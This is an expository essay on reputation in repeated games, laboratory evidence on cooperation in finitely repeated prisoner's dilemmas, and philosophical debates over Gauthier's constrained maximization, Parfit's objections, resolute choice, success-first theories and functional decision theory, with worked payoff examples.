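Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. Her Stackelberg strategy is the one she would most like to commit to publicly, and her Stackelberg payoff is what she would get by doing so. If her opponents think there is some chance, however small, that she is a type who always plays that strategy, then her payoff in any Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as her discount factor approaches 1.

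The chain store shows how the proof works. It now faces an endless series of rivals, who again start with a 10 per cent belief that it is tough, and we assume it always fights. A rival enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/2. By Bayes' rule, a fight then at least doubles the belief that the chain is tough, so the belief rises to at least 20 per cent after one fight, 40 after two and 80 after three. A fourth rival would put the chance of a fight at 80 per cent or more and stay out. The chain therefore has to fight at most three times, whatever equilibrium it is in.

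At worst, those three fights come first. If *d* is the discount factor for each successive town, the chain's discounted average payoff per town is then 2d³ − (1 − d³). This is 1.91 when *d* is 0.99 and 1.19 when *d* is 0.9, compared with 2 for a chain that could commit to fighting. When *d* is 0.5, the guaranteed average is −0.63, which is worse than giving in.

Reputation helps with the problem that repeated games have too many equilibria. According to Manea's *Reputation*, a patient player facing short-lived opponents may end up with any of a wide range of payoffs if the game is common knowledge, but a small chance that she is a committed type rules out the low ones. She can then use causal reasoning to get nearly everything a binding promise would have secured, without relying on her community to have already settled on a good pattern of play.

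The guarantee has conditions. When the opponent is also long-lived, the limit is generally lower, according to *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*. A patient opponent may refuse to give the response the player wants because he fears what she would do to him later. The player must also survive long enough to build a reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that when the players' actions can end the game early, the expected number of rounds may be too small for this. For example, a chain might go bankrupt after two price wars, before it has built a reputation for fighting.

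### When others see conduct only dimly

The rivals could see for certain whether the chain had fought, but customers often have only imperfect evidence of a seller's conduct. At a restaurant, for example, 90 per cent of meals might be good if the chef takes care and 60 per cent if he does not. Customers taste the meal but do not see whether he took care. They think he may be a devoted chef, who always takes care, or an ordinary one, who takes care only when it is in his interest.

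Suppose a devoted chef serves about 10 bad meals in every 100, a careless one serves about 40, and customers expect an ordinary chef to be careless. If they start out 50 per cent sure that a chef is devoted, one bad meal cuts this to 20 per cent. If they start out 99 per cent sure, one bad meal cuts it only to 96 per cent. An ordinary chef with an excellent reputation therefore loses little by being careless tonight, so he is tempted to relax. But after enough meals, customers can tell from the share of bad ones whether he is devoted or careless.

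An ordinary chef would have no reputational reason to take care every night if customers expected him to. They would learn nothing about his type from a bad meal, because both kinds of chef would produce bad meals equally often, so a bad meal would not hurt his reputation. More generally, the economists Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that, under imperfect monitoring and some technical conditions, a player cannot permanently keep up a reputation for conduct that would be against her interest in a one-shot interaction. Her opponents eventually learn her type, and play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the game in which they knew it from the start.

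Their theorem is consistent with the guarantee for patient players, which concerns the value of the whole series of dealings as judged at the start. A reputation may last long enough to be worth a great deal. But in the long run, people who see a causal agent's conduct only imperfectly learn what type she is. She then has to rely on whatever their threats and rewards can sustain when her type is no longer in doubt.

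Concern for reputation can also do harm. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki illustrated this in 2003 with a car mechanic. Some cars need a new engine and others only a tune-up, and the motorist cannot tell which. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. A good one wants to make the right repair, but he also wants future customers, who can see his past repairs.

Suppose half of all cars need a new engine and the rest need only a tune-up. A bad mechanic replaces the engine every time. Motorists think there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular mechanic is bad, and they would not hire him if they put the chance above 30 per cent. If a good mechanic always made the right repair, replacing one engine would raise their estimate to 33 per cent, and he would get no more business. A tune-up would prove that he is not bad. A good mechanic who cares enough about future business will therefore give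 the next car a tune-up even when it needs an engine. The motorist foresees this and does not hire him.

So motorists already refuse him at 20 per cent. If their suspicion starts at 12 per cent, one engine replacement would raise it to 21 per cent, above the new limit, and the same argument applies at this lower level. Ely and Välimäki showed that the mechanic's expected earnings fall towards zero as he becomes more patient. Here patience makes a causal agent with an accurate world model worse off. Motorists would gladly hire a mechanic if they knew that he ignored his reputation and just fixed cars, at least until he had an unlucky run of broken engines.

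### What people do in the laboratory

If people cooperate to be taken for a trustworthy type, they should cooperate for most of a finite game and stop near the end. They should also cooperate more when their partners have better reason to think such types exist. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this by manipulating what subjects believed about their partners.

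Each subject made 200 choices. One group, the Partners, played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. The Strangers changed partner after every round, so they could not build a reputation. Two other groups also played ten-round games, but with a chance that the opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat. The chance was 50 per cent in one group and 0.1 per cent in the other.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) later reanalysed the raw data on the Partners, a single session of 14 people. Cooperation in round one rose from 36 per cent in the first game to 86 per cent in the twentieth, while cooperation in round ten fell from 14 per cent to zero. According to the review of experiments in the paper's online appendix, by the end of the session every group except the Strangers had more than 60 per cent cooperation in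 round one, more than 50 per cent for at least six rounds and less than 10 per cent in the last. Cooperation was highest among those with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the computer.

This is close to what Kreps and colleagues had predicted. The Strangers' cooperation is harder to explain by reputation alone. Fewer than 30 per cent of them cooperated in their last ten rounds, but Andreoni and Miller found that their cooperation persisted even after 200 one-shot games. They concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic types, and that the reputations in the other groups were "well-deserved". If so, the causal agents in the laboratory had real cooperators to imitate. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) also compared one-shot games with ten-round games. They found more cooperation in the repeated games but some in both, and concluded that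 neither altruism nor reputation building alone could explain the results.

Researchers disagreed for years about whether experience leads people towards backward induction. In the 1980s, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had subjects play 25 ten-round games. The average round in which players intended to make their first defection fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. But among Andreoni and Miller's Partners, the first defection came later with experience.

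Embrey and colleagues ran a larger experiment to find out why. Their subjects played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. Each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the "easy" version, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the "difficult" version, the defector got 87 and the cooperator got 5.

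They compared two simple strategies: always defecting, and cooperating until the partner defects. In the easy eight-round game, two players who use the second strategy get 408 each, while someone who always defects against it gets 336. Against a partner who always defects, a player who uses the second strategy gets 295, while one who also always defects gets 312. The second strategy is therefore better if the chance that the partner will also use it is above 17/89, or 19 per cent. The table gives this threshold for each game, along with the cooperation rates in games 16 to 30.

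| Game | Confidence in partner needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

Embrey and colleagues designed the two middle games so that cooperating required the same confidence in a partner. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, although one lasted four rounds and the other eight. Subjects seem to have weighed what they could gain from a cooperative partner against what they could lose to a defector. If they had cooperated because they could not reason back through so many rounds, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation. Cooperation was 4 per cent or less in the last round of every game, when no rounds remained for it to influence.

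The conflicting results about experience came from two kinds of learning. Subjects first learned to cooperate steadily up to some planned round and then defect, which increased cooperation early in each game. They then learned to defect earlier. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues used what each subject had learned to simulate longer experience. First-round cooperation in this game was still above 80 per cent after hundreds of simulated games, but in the other three games it soon fell below 10 per cent. Removing the most cooperative subjects from the simulations sped up the decline only a little, which suggests that imitation of a few loyal types is not the main reason the decline is slow.

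People cooperate more when the end is uncertain, even if the expected length is the same. *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (Dal Bó 2002) compared games of exactly four rounds with games that had a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round, which average four rounds. Subjects cooperated 21 per cent of the time in the first kind and 38 per cent in the second. In later work on games without a fixed end, Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that people do not reliably cooperate just because cooperation is an equilibrium. As in the fixed-length games, their choice also depends on how confident they must be in a partner for cooperation to be worthwhile.

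In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects in such games what they thought the other player would do. The subjects were generally accurate, despite some systematic errors, and expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a fixed end. This is some evidence that ordinary people have the kind of world model that defenders of CDT have in mind, at least for simple games.

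Other experiments fit the theory of imitated types less well. Embrey and colleagues describe a study by Caleb Cox and others in which the first player to move could see how the second had behaved in an earlier finite game. The researchers expected this to remove the doubt on which reputation depends, but cooperation increased. However, a record of past choices does not show what someone was thinking, and a person who cooperated for most of a game may look more trustworthy than someone whose record is unknown. John Kagel and Peter McGee had people play in teams of two and studied their discussions. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same.

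The longest of these experiments suggests that backward induction may never fully eliminate cooperation among people. Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Initially, players began defecting earlier in the games, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this substantially lowered their payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a causal agent who knew she was facing one of these players would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

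## Gauthier's case for choosing dispositions rather than acts

A causal agent defects in the last round of a ten-round game even against a partner she knows to be loyal, because he has no later round in which to respond. The philosopher David Gauthier thought a rational person could cooperate in that round too. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) took up a question he credited to Thomas Hobbes's "Foole": even if it is rational for someone to make an agreement, why is it rational for her to keep it when breaking it would benefit her more?

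Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what she expects will best serve her own aims. A *constrained maximizer* will do her part in a fair arrangement that benefits everyone, provided she can expect to gain from it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates with people she expects to do the same and defects against the rest. Gauthier wanted to show that even people with no concern for one another have reason to restrain themselves in this way.

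Gauthier's argument does not rely on reputation, since it is meant to hold for a single dealing with no later consequences. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Preference's Progress*, the players first settle what dispositions to have, then try to read each other, and only then choose separately whether to cooperate. A constrained maximizer benefits because people who can see that she would cooperate become willing to cooperate with her. She gains nothing afterwards from having proved trustworthy. She would keep her side of the bargain even if she moved second and had already seen her partner cooperate. Neither CDT nor EDT recommends doing so, just as neither recommends that the hitchhiker pay once he is in town.

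Some critics think that saying a rational player would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma contradicts the basic logic of game theory. Sugden replies in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that a player's payoffs can record what she would choose if the outcome depended on her alone, which leaves open how she should choose when it also depends on someone else.

Sugden thinks the constrained maximizer resembles a footballer who must pass to a team-mate with no time to talk. They have an 11 per cent chance of scoring if both go right, a 10 per cent chance if both go left, and no chance if they split up. A player who asks only "What should I do, given what he will do?" has no decisive reason to go right, because right is better only if her team-mate goes right too. If they ask what they should do together, they should obviously both go right. A constrained maximizer also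 thinks of her act as her part in a joint plan. But a footballer who expects her team-mate to go right does best to go right too, while a player who expects her partner to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma would do better to defect, so Gauthier still had to explain why she should cooperate.

### How well people must read one another

If everyone could see everyone else's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them, but they would be easy to exploit if dispositions were hidden. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions imperfectly but better than chance. Whether constraint benefits an agent then depends on how often people misread each other.

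The payoff is 1 for exploiting a cooperator, u″ for mutual cooperation, u′ for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, with u″ greater than u′. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, she is deceived and exploited with probability *q*.

A constrained maximizer starts from u′, which she gets whenever both players defect. She gains u″ − u′ if she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other. She loses u′ if a straightforward maximizer exploits her. Her expected payoff is

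u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximizer also gets u′ unless she meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her, which brings her an extra 1 − u′. Her expected payoff is

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Constraint pays when a constrained maximizer expects more than a straightforward one. Subtracting u′ from both payoffs and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives the condition

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

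The fraction (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) compares what a successful cheat gains with what each of two cooperators gains. It is always above 1, because exploiting someone yields more than cooperating with her. The rest of the right-hand side comes from the risk of meeting straightforward maximizers, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

Suppose u″ is 2/3, u′ is 1/3 and half the population is constrained. The right-hand side is then 2 + 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If two constrained maximizers recognise each other 60 per cent of the time and are exploited 10 per cent of the time, a constrained maximizer expects about 0.42 and a straightforward one 0.37. If the rate of exploitation rises to 30 per cent, the constrained maximizer expects about 0.38 and the straightforward one 0.43, so constraint is no longer the better disposition. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from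 the earlier games, *p* must be more than 2.5 times *q*.

The formula assumes that two constrained maximizers who fail to recognise each other both defect. In practice, one might recognise the other and cooperate, while the other misreads her and defects. Franssen (1994) refined Gauthier's argument to allow for this accidental exploitation in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. Suppose each player reads the other correctly with probability *a*, independently of how the other reads her. With u″ at 2/3 and u′ at 1/3, a constrained maximizer expects (a + r)/3 and a straightforward maximizer expects (1 + 2r − 2ar)/3. Constraint therefore gives the higher expected utility when *a* is above (1 + r)/(1 + 2r).

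| Share of constrained maximizers | Smallest ratio of *p* to *q* | Accuracy needed if each player reads the other independently |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 25% | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |

People must therefore be able to recognize one another's dispositions at a rate well above chance, particularly where constrained maximizers are scarce. How accurately they actually do so has to be tested by experiment.

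The condition also treats *r*, the share of constrained maximizers, as fixed. Franssen objects that Gauthier's argument arguably applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, not to a population of rational agents. If everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on their choices. Gauthier claimed that a population of constrained maximizers would be stable, much as the biologist Robert Trivers had claimed for animals that return favours. With the payoffs in the table, this is true if *p* is more than twice *q*. But a population of straightforward maximizers is stable too, because a lone constrained maximizer has nobody to cooperate with and is sometimes exploited. As in repeated games, good reasoning by each person does not determine which pattern the community ends up in.

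### A useful disposition and a disastrous act

If the condition holds, people do better by being constrained. Gauthier also held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to make the choices that express it. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle. Without it, Gauthier would have shown only that people benefit from being the kind of person who keeps agreements, which Parfit had already granted.

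In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit first points out that it would be even better to seem trustworthy while secretly remaining self-interested than to be trustworthy. Gauthier had replied that people are too translucent to manage this. He later gave up that claim and suggested that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would probably outweigh the losses from keeping promises one could have broken. Parfit asks what those benefits are if insincere promises would be believed just as readily. He concludes that Gauthier needs his original claim, and grants it for the sake of argument.

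Parfit then imagines that he is on a desert island with a man who can read his dispositions and tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. Parfit can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he succeeds. But the man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both to pieces unless Parfit gives him a coconut. Chappell tells a variation of this story, in which Joe is disposed to ignore threats and Tom threatens him because of a mental glitch.

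Gauthier at first accepted that Parfit should refuse and die, since he had good reason to acquire the disposition. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. On this view, Parfit could hand over the coconut, because the disposition has turned out badly. Parfit responds with a case in which he would have died some time ago if he had not learned to ignore threats. The disposition has then given him extra years of life, so on Gauthier's revised view he should again refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

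Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be worth having at the moment of acting. Parfit could then give up the coconut in every version of the story. But Gauthier would lose his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement. When the time comes to keep it, someone who could break it quickly and in secret would be better off without that disposition.

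In Parfit's other main example, Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats are useless. Taking the drug is rational. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier replied that these acts do some good, because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit therefore adds that the robber watched the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now serve no purpose, yet on Gauthier's view they are still rational because they come from an advantageous state of mind.

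Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they believed his theory. Parfit agrees that this might be true but denies that it supports the theory. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, they would have a practical reason to acquire that belief, but the belief would still be false. Gauthier had accepted that someone in the power of such a demon could rationally hold false beliefs about rationality.

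Darwall traces the dispute to a difference over where a theory of rationality should start. Parfit starts with an aim, that a person's life should go well, and uses it to assess dispositions and acts separately. Gauthier starts with a rational person and asks what she would be disposed to do. In his view, if she is disposed to do something, no separate fact about the act could make it irrational for her. But he decides what a rational person is like by asking which disposition will bring her the most utility. Darwall objects that an aim that can be used to assess dispositions can also be used to assess acts, so Gauthier needs some reason for applying it only to dispositions.

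### Assurances and threats

Gauthier later changed his mind about threats but continued to defend promises. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes Gauthier's 1994 theory, in which an agent should form an intention only if she expects that carrying it out will leave her better off than if she had never formed it. When the time comes, she should carry it out only if she still expects this.

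The hitchhiker passes this test. Paying $1,000 in town leaves him much better off than if he had never intended to pay and the driver had left him in the desert. A country that intends to retaliate against a nuclear attack fails it. If the threat does not deter the enemy, retaliating only adds to the destruction, and the country ends up worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier called intentions like the hitchhiker's assurances and those like the country's threats.

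This separates promising from the most repugnant cases, but it also rules out some threats that would reduce expected harm. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation would do another 100. A sincere threat to retaliate that cut the chance of attack from 50 to 5 per cent would reduce the expected harm from 50 units to 10. Gauthier's later theory still rules out the threat, because the agent might have to carry it out.

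Gauthier's theory also rules out some cooperation. MacIntosh imagines a partner who will make it 80 per cent likely that he cooperates first if the agent makes it certain that she will cooperate second. Suppose the payoffs are 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Her intention to cooperate is then worth 2.4 on average, compared with 1 if both defect. But one time in five she would have to cooperate after he had defected, and would get nothing. Gauthier conceded that his theory forbids her to form this intention.

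Gauthier's later theory answers only the simplest form of Parfit's objection. If a man's disposition to ignore threats would bring him nothing but a fatal explosion, he would be better off without it, so he should hand over the coconut. But if the disposition saved his life years ago, he is still better off for having had it, and the theory seems to imply that he should ignore the threat now, even though he will die.

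MacIntosh adds that the theory has conflicting implications. Suppose a country's leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. The theory implies that she should, because refusing would leave her exposed to attack, but also that she should not, because she would end up with an intention that the theory rules out. Parfit would not see a contradiction here since, as Darwall points out, acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts.

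### Why not change back?

Suppose the driver has read the traveller's face, believed him and brought him to town. The traveller can gain nothing more from his disposition to pay. MacIntosh argues that the same reasoning that led him to adopt it now favours replacing it with a disposition to keep his money. If rational people act on the disposition that was best to adopt most recently, he will refuse to pay. The driver can foresee this, so she would leave him in the desert. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem and thinks it undermines both of Gauthier's theories.

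Gauthier could reply that the traveller needs a disposition he will keep, because one he would drop in town would never have convinced the driver. MacIntosh agrees that the traveller would want such a disposition. But if he cannot drop it, it forces him to pay, as a strong habit or hypnosis might. That explains why he pays but doesn't show that paying is the rational choice.

The philosopher Edward McClennen gave a different account of how an agent can stick to a plan. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, describes McClennen's "resolute chooser", who works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution. In the desert, the traveller's best available plan is to accept the ride and pay in town. If he resolves to do this, he pays, because he judges the payment by how good the plan looked when he made it instead of deciding afresh at the cash machine.

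Resolute choice also fills a gap in Gauthier's account. Greene points out that Gauthier told people to follow the plan that was best at some earlier time but didn't say which time. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is the best plan before the prediction, and taking both is the best plan after it. McClennen's agent follows the plan that was best when she made her resolution. If she first hears of the prediction when she is already in front of the boxes, she has had no chance to make a resolution beforehand, so she takes both. Under Christopher Meacham's rule, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do, so she doesn't need to have made an actual resolution.

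Parfit's objection also applies to a resolute chooser. Gauthier said that someone whose threat had failed should carry it out because her earlier policy depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit asked why she should "remain faithful now". McClennen describes an agent who does remain faithful, and who gains by it whenever others can see that she will. But his account does not persuade someone who thinks that only the effects of the present act can give her a reason.

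### Changing what the agent wants

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, thinks the agent should change her preferences rather than her rule of choice. He finds two incompatible ideas in *Morals by Agreement*. In some passages, a constrained maximizer seems to have a mechanism that keeps her from doing what she would prefer, while in others she seems to have acquired a preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. MacIntosh argues that only the second idea makes cooperation both voluntary and rational, because the agent is then doing what she most wants to do.

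Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player comes to value cooperating with a like-minded partner at an extra 2.5, whatever else results. Mutual cooperation is now worth 5.5 to her and exploiting him only 5, so she cooperates, and partners who can read her preferences know that she will. By her old values, the change was worthwhile because it raised her expected payoff from 1 to 3. It also solves the reversion problem, because by her new values she has no reason to change back after he cooperates, since that would stop her from doing what she now prefers.

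It also lets a follower of CDT cooperate in a one-shot interaction without following another rule. Both when she alters her values and when she later cooperates, she chooses the act with the best causal consequences by the values she holds at that time. MacIntosh's agent does adjust her payoffs, which Soares had called a hack, but she has a reason to do so based on what she wanted before. However, she is no longer constrained in Gauthier's sense, because she gives nothing up by cooperating.

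She also has to be able to change what she wants. A person cannot usually acquire a desire just by seeing that it would be useful. MacIntosh argues that a fully rational agent's desires would change automatically, as her beliefs do when she gets new evidence. That is a strong claim about rationality, and few people could meet this standard, though an agent who could rewrite her own values would find it easier.

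MacIntosh accepts the conclusions about threats that Gauthier came to reject. If Joe would benefit from becoming someone who ignores threats, he should come to want to defy Tom more than he wants to live. When Tom slips up, Joe then does what he most wants, which answers the charge that he is acting against his own preferences. This will not satisfy a follower of the Self-interest Theory, because the explosion is just as bad for Joe whatever he has come to want.

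### Success as the test

Greene defends the general idea behind Gauthier's theory, that a good theory of choice is one whose followers do well. He calls theories built on this idea "success-first" and compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist testing medicines. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what we vary in the test. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes does better. If we vary the decision theory that the agent adopts before the prediction, people whose theory recommends taking one box tend to end up far richer. Both tests measure causal effects. Greene argues that the real disagreement for causal theorists is over whether to test acts or theories.

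Greene does not think this test favours EDT. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses, followers of EDT take both and tend to end up as poor as followers of CDT. Greene also considers Susan, who enjoys smoking and believes it is correlated with lung cancer only because a single condition tends to cause both. Neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition, so by avoiding cigarettes she would lose some pleasure without protecting herself. According to a success-first theory, she should therefore smoke.

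Chappell argued in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that success cannot be the test, because irrational people are sometimes rewarded for being irrational. A demon might scan people's brains and torture anyone who reasons too well. Greene would exclude this case because he requires that rewards and punishments not depend on which decision theory the agent uses, just as nobody would judge a flu treatment by a trial in which someone poisoned all the patients who received it. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement because the predictor responds to the choice she expects the agent to make, regardless of how the agent arrives at it. One of Chappell's commenters similarly replied that the rival theories are designed for situations in which only what an agent would do matters.

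Gauthier can use the same requirement to answer Schelling's Case and deny that the man's success makes burning his manuscripts rational. If the robber leaves because he can see that the man will not open the safe, a man who refused to open it but otherwise behaved sensibly would do better than one who also burned his manuscripts. If only a drugged man can convince the robber, the man is rewarded for being drugged, and we learn nothing from the case about how to choose.

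The threat-ignorer is harder to set aside, because Tom does respond to what Joe would do. Suppose that Joe would lose 100 units of utility over a lifetime of giving in to Tom, and 10,000 if he were blown up. Ignoring threats is the more successful policy if the chance that Tom ever mistakenly threatens him anyway is below 1 per cent. Greene's test then supports a theory on which Joe should refuse even when Tom is standing there with the bomb. Another commenter on Chappell's post argued that Joe really wants Tom to believe that Joe will ignore threats, and that if Tom does believe it, ignoring them is Joe's best reply. That is true as long as Tom acts on his belief and leaves Joe alone. Once Tom has made the threat anyway, Joe's best reply is to give in and shine Tom's shoes.

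Chappell also said that someone who takes both boxes envies the other person's disposition, not her choice. The person who takes both wishes she had that disposition so that the predictor would fill the opaque box, and she would then like to surprise everyone by taking both. Greene's test does not allow for this wish, since an accurate predictor would usually foresee the surprise. A causal theorist can agree that the surprise would usually fail and still say that taking both is the better act whatever the predictor has done.

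Greene tests theories rather than acts mainly because it seems odd to him that rationality would hold people back. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he suggests, the one who tends to do better is more rational. Parfit doesn't find this odd, because bad reasoning about facts can also benefit people, and nobody concludes that this makes it good reasoning. Greene can reply that theories of practical choice are meant to help people achieve their aims, while theories of belief are meant to help them find the truth. This explains why success matters more for a decision theory than for a theory of evidence, but a defender of CDT can still say that a decision theory should identify the best act in the situation the agent is actually in.

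Success-first theories also face a problem when a prediction is made very early. If someone predicted an agent's choice before she was born, no decision theory she adopts can affect the prediction, and Greene says an experiment on such cases would test whatever produced the agent. He also doubts that Meacham's rule reliably recommends taking one box, because the best strategy to bind oneself to depends on whether the prediction has already been made. He suggests that functional decision theory might solve this problem, since its recommendations don't depend on when the agent could have influenced the predictor.

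## The case for functional decision theory

Gauthier's agent keeps her word because she acquired a disposition to do so beforehand, and McClennen's because she resolved to. Functional decision theory (FDT) requires no such earlier step. Under FDT, a traveller who first considers whether to pay when he is at the cash machine should still pay, because the driver predicted the outcome of the reasoning the traveller is doing now.

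### From updateless to functional decision theory

The theory grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a blog about rationality, where Wei Dai proposed an updateless decision theory in 2009. Its agent compares plans that each cover everything she might observe, and rates them using the probabilities she held before observing anything. She then follows the best plan, even if what she has since seen makes another act look better. As *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) explains, she does whatever her earlier self would have committed her to do.

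*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) takes up a question Nozick put to people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a gene makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among carriers and from 11 to 8 per cent among everyone else. Choosing to chew is evidence that one has the gene, just as taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Nozick asked what difference between the cases could justify chewing the gum but leaving the $1,000.

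Yudkowsky distinguished Newcomb's problem from the gum problem by asking whether a causal agent would want to commit to a choice in advance. She would commit to taking one box before the prediction is made, but she has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that would not change her genes. Commitment helps in Newcomb's problem because the predictor reasons about how she will decide. Timeless decision theory therefore represents a decision as the output of an abstract computation, on which the predictor's forecast also depends.

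Yudkowsky and Soares developed these ideas into FDT in 2017. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it to academic philosophers in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

### How the procedure works

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees one display can be almost sure what is on the other. Both displays depend on the same function, so if its output were different, both would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

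Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would write a different number if the calculator displayed one. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would not change the color of the one in Tokyo.

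An FDT agent thinks of her way of deciding as a function that takes her beliefs, aims and observations and outputs an act. She looks for everything else that computes this function or contains a good model of it, such as a copy of her or a person who has predicted her. For each act open to her, she imagines that the function outputs that act, adjusting everything that depends on the function and holding the rest of the world fixed. She then chooses the act with the best result.

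The formulas for the two theories look alike:

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E(V | …) is the expected utility under the supposition after the bar, and *x* is what the agent has observed. *P* stands for her probabilities and *G* for her map of what depends on what. A CDT agent includes only causal connections in this map, while an FDT agent also includes logical ones.

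The formulas for CDT and FDT differ in two ways. A follower of CDT imagines setting her physical act, while an FDT agent imagines setting the output of her decision procedure. A follower of CDT also takes what she has seen as settled, whereas an FDT agent treats it as an input to her decision procedure, so she can consider an output that would probably have prevented her from seeing it. Most of the disputed recommendations come from this second difference. When nobody has copied or predicted the agent, the two theories normally give the same advice.

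### Playing against a twin

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's winnings are as follows.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Twins who follow CDT both defect and get $1,000 each. An FDT agent notices that her twin is computing the same function from the same inputs. She ignores the two outcomes in which they choose differently, because a function cannot have two outputs for the same input. She then compares the $1,000 she gets if they both defect with the $1,000,000 she gets if they both cooperate, and she cooperates.

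EDT also recommends cooperating, but only because cooperating would be evidence that the twin cooperates too. The two theories disagree in another case from the paper. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and may then send her a letter demanding $1,000. He sends it only if the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will not. If she follows EDT and receives the letter, she pays, because paying is a sure sign that her house has no termites.

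An FDT agent refuses, because whether the house has termites does not depend on her decision procedure. If 1 per cent of houses have termites, homeowners who would refuse lose $10,000 on average. Those who would pay lose the same $10,000 to termites and another $990 to the letter writer. CDT agents also refuse.

### A game that nobody will remember

In the comments on his 2014 post, Soares described a game designed to rule out the effects of reputation. You play a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of yourself. The experimenter then takes away the copy's winnings, destroys all records, and merges the two of you into one person who remembers nothing. You keep your own winnings and think they are a gift for sleeping in the laboratory. You had never imagined such a situation, so you had no plan for it.

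When two copies of an agent play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting has no later consequences, and nobody can learn anything about a player's character. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies that follow causal decision theory (CDT) both defect and get 1 each, while two that follow functional decision theory (FDT) both cooperate and get 3 each. The CDT and FDT agents can have equally good models of the world, so the difference in payoffs comes from their decision rules.

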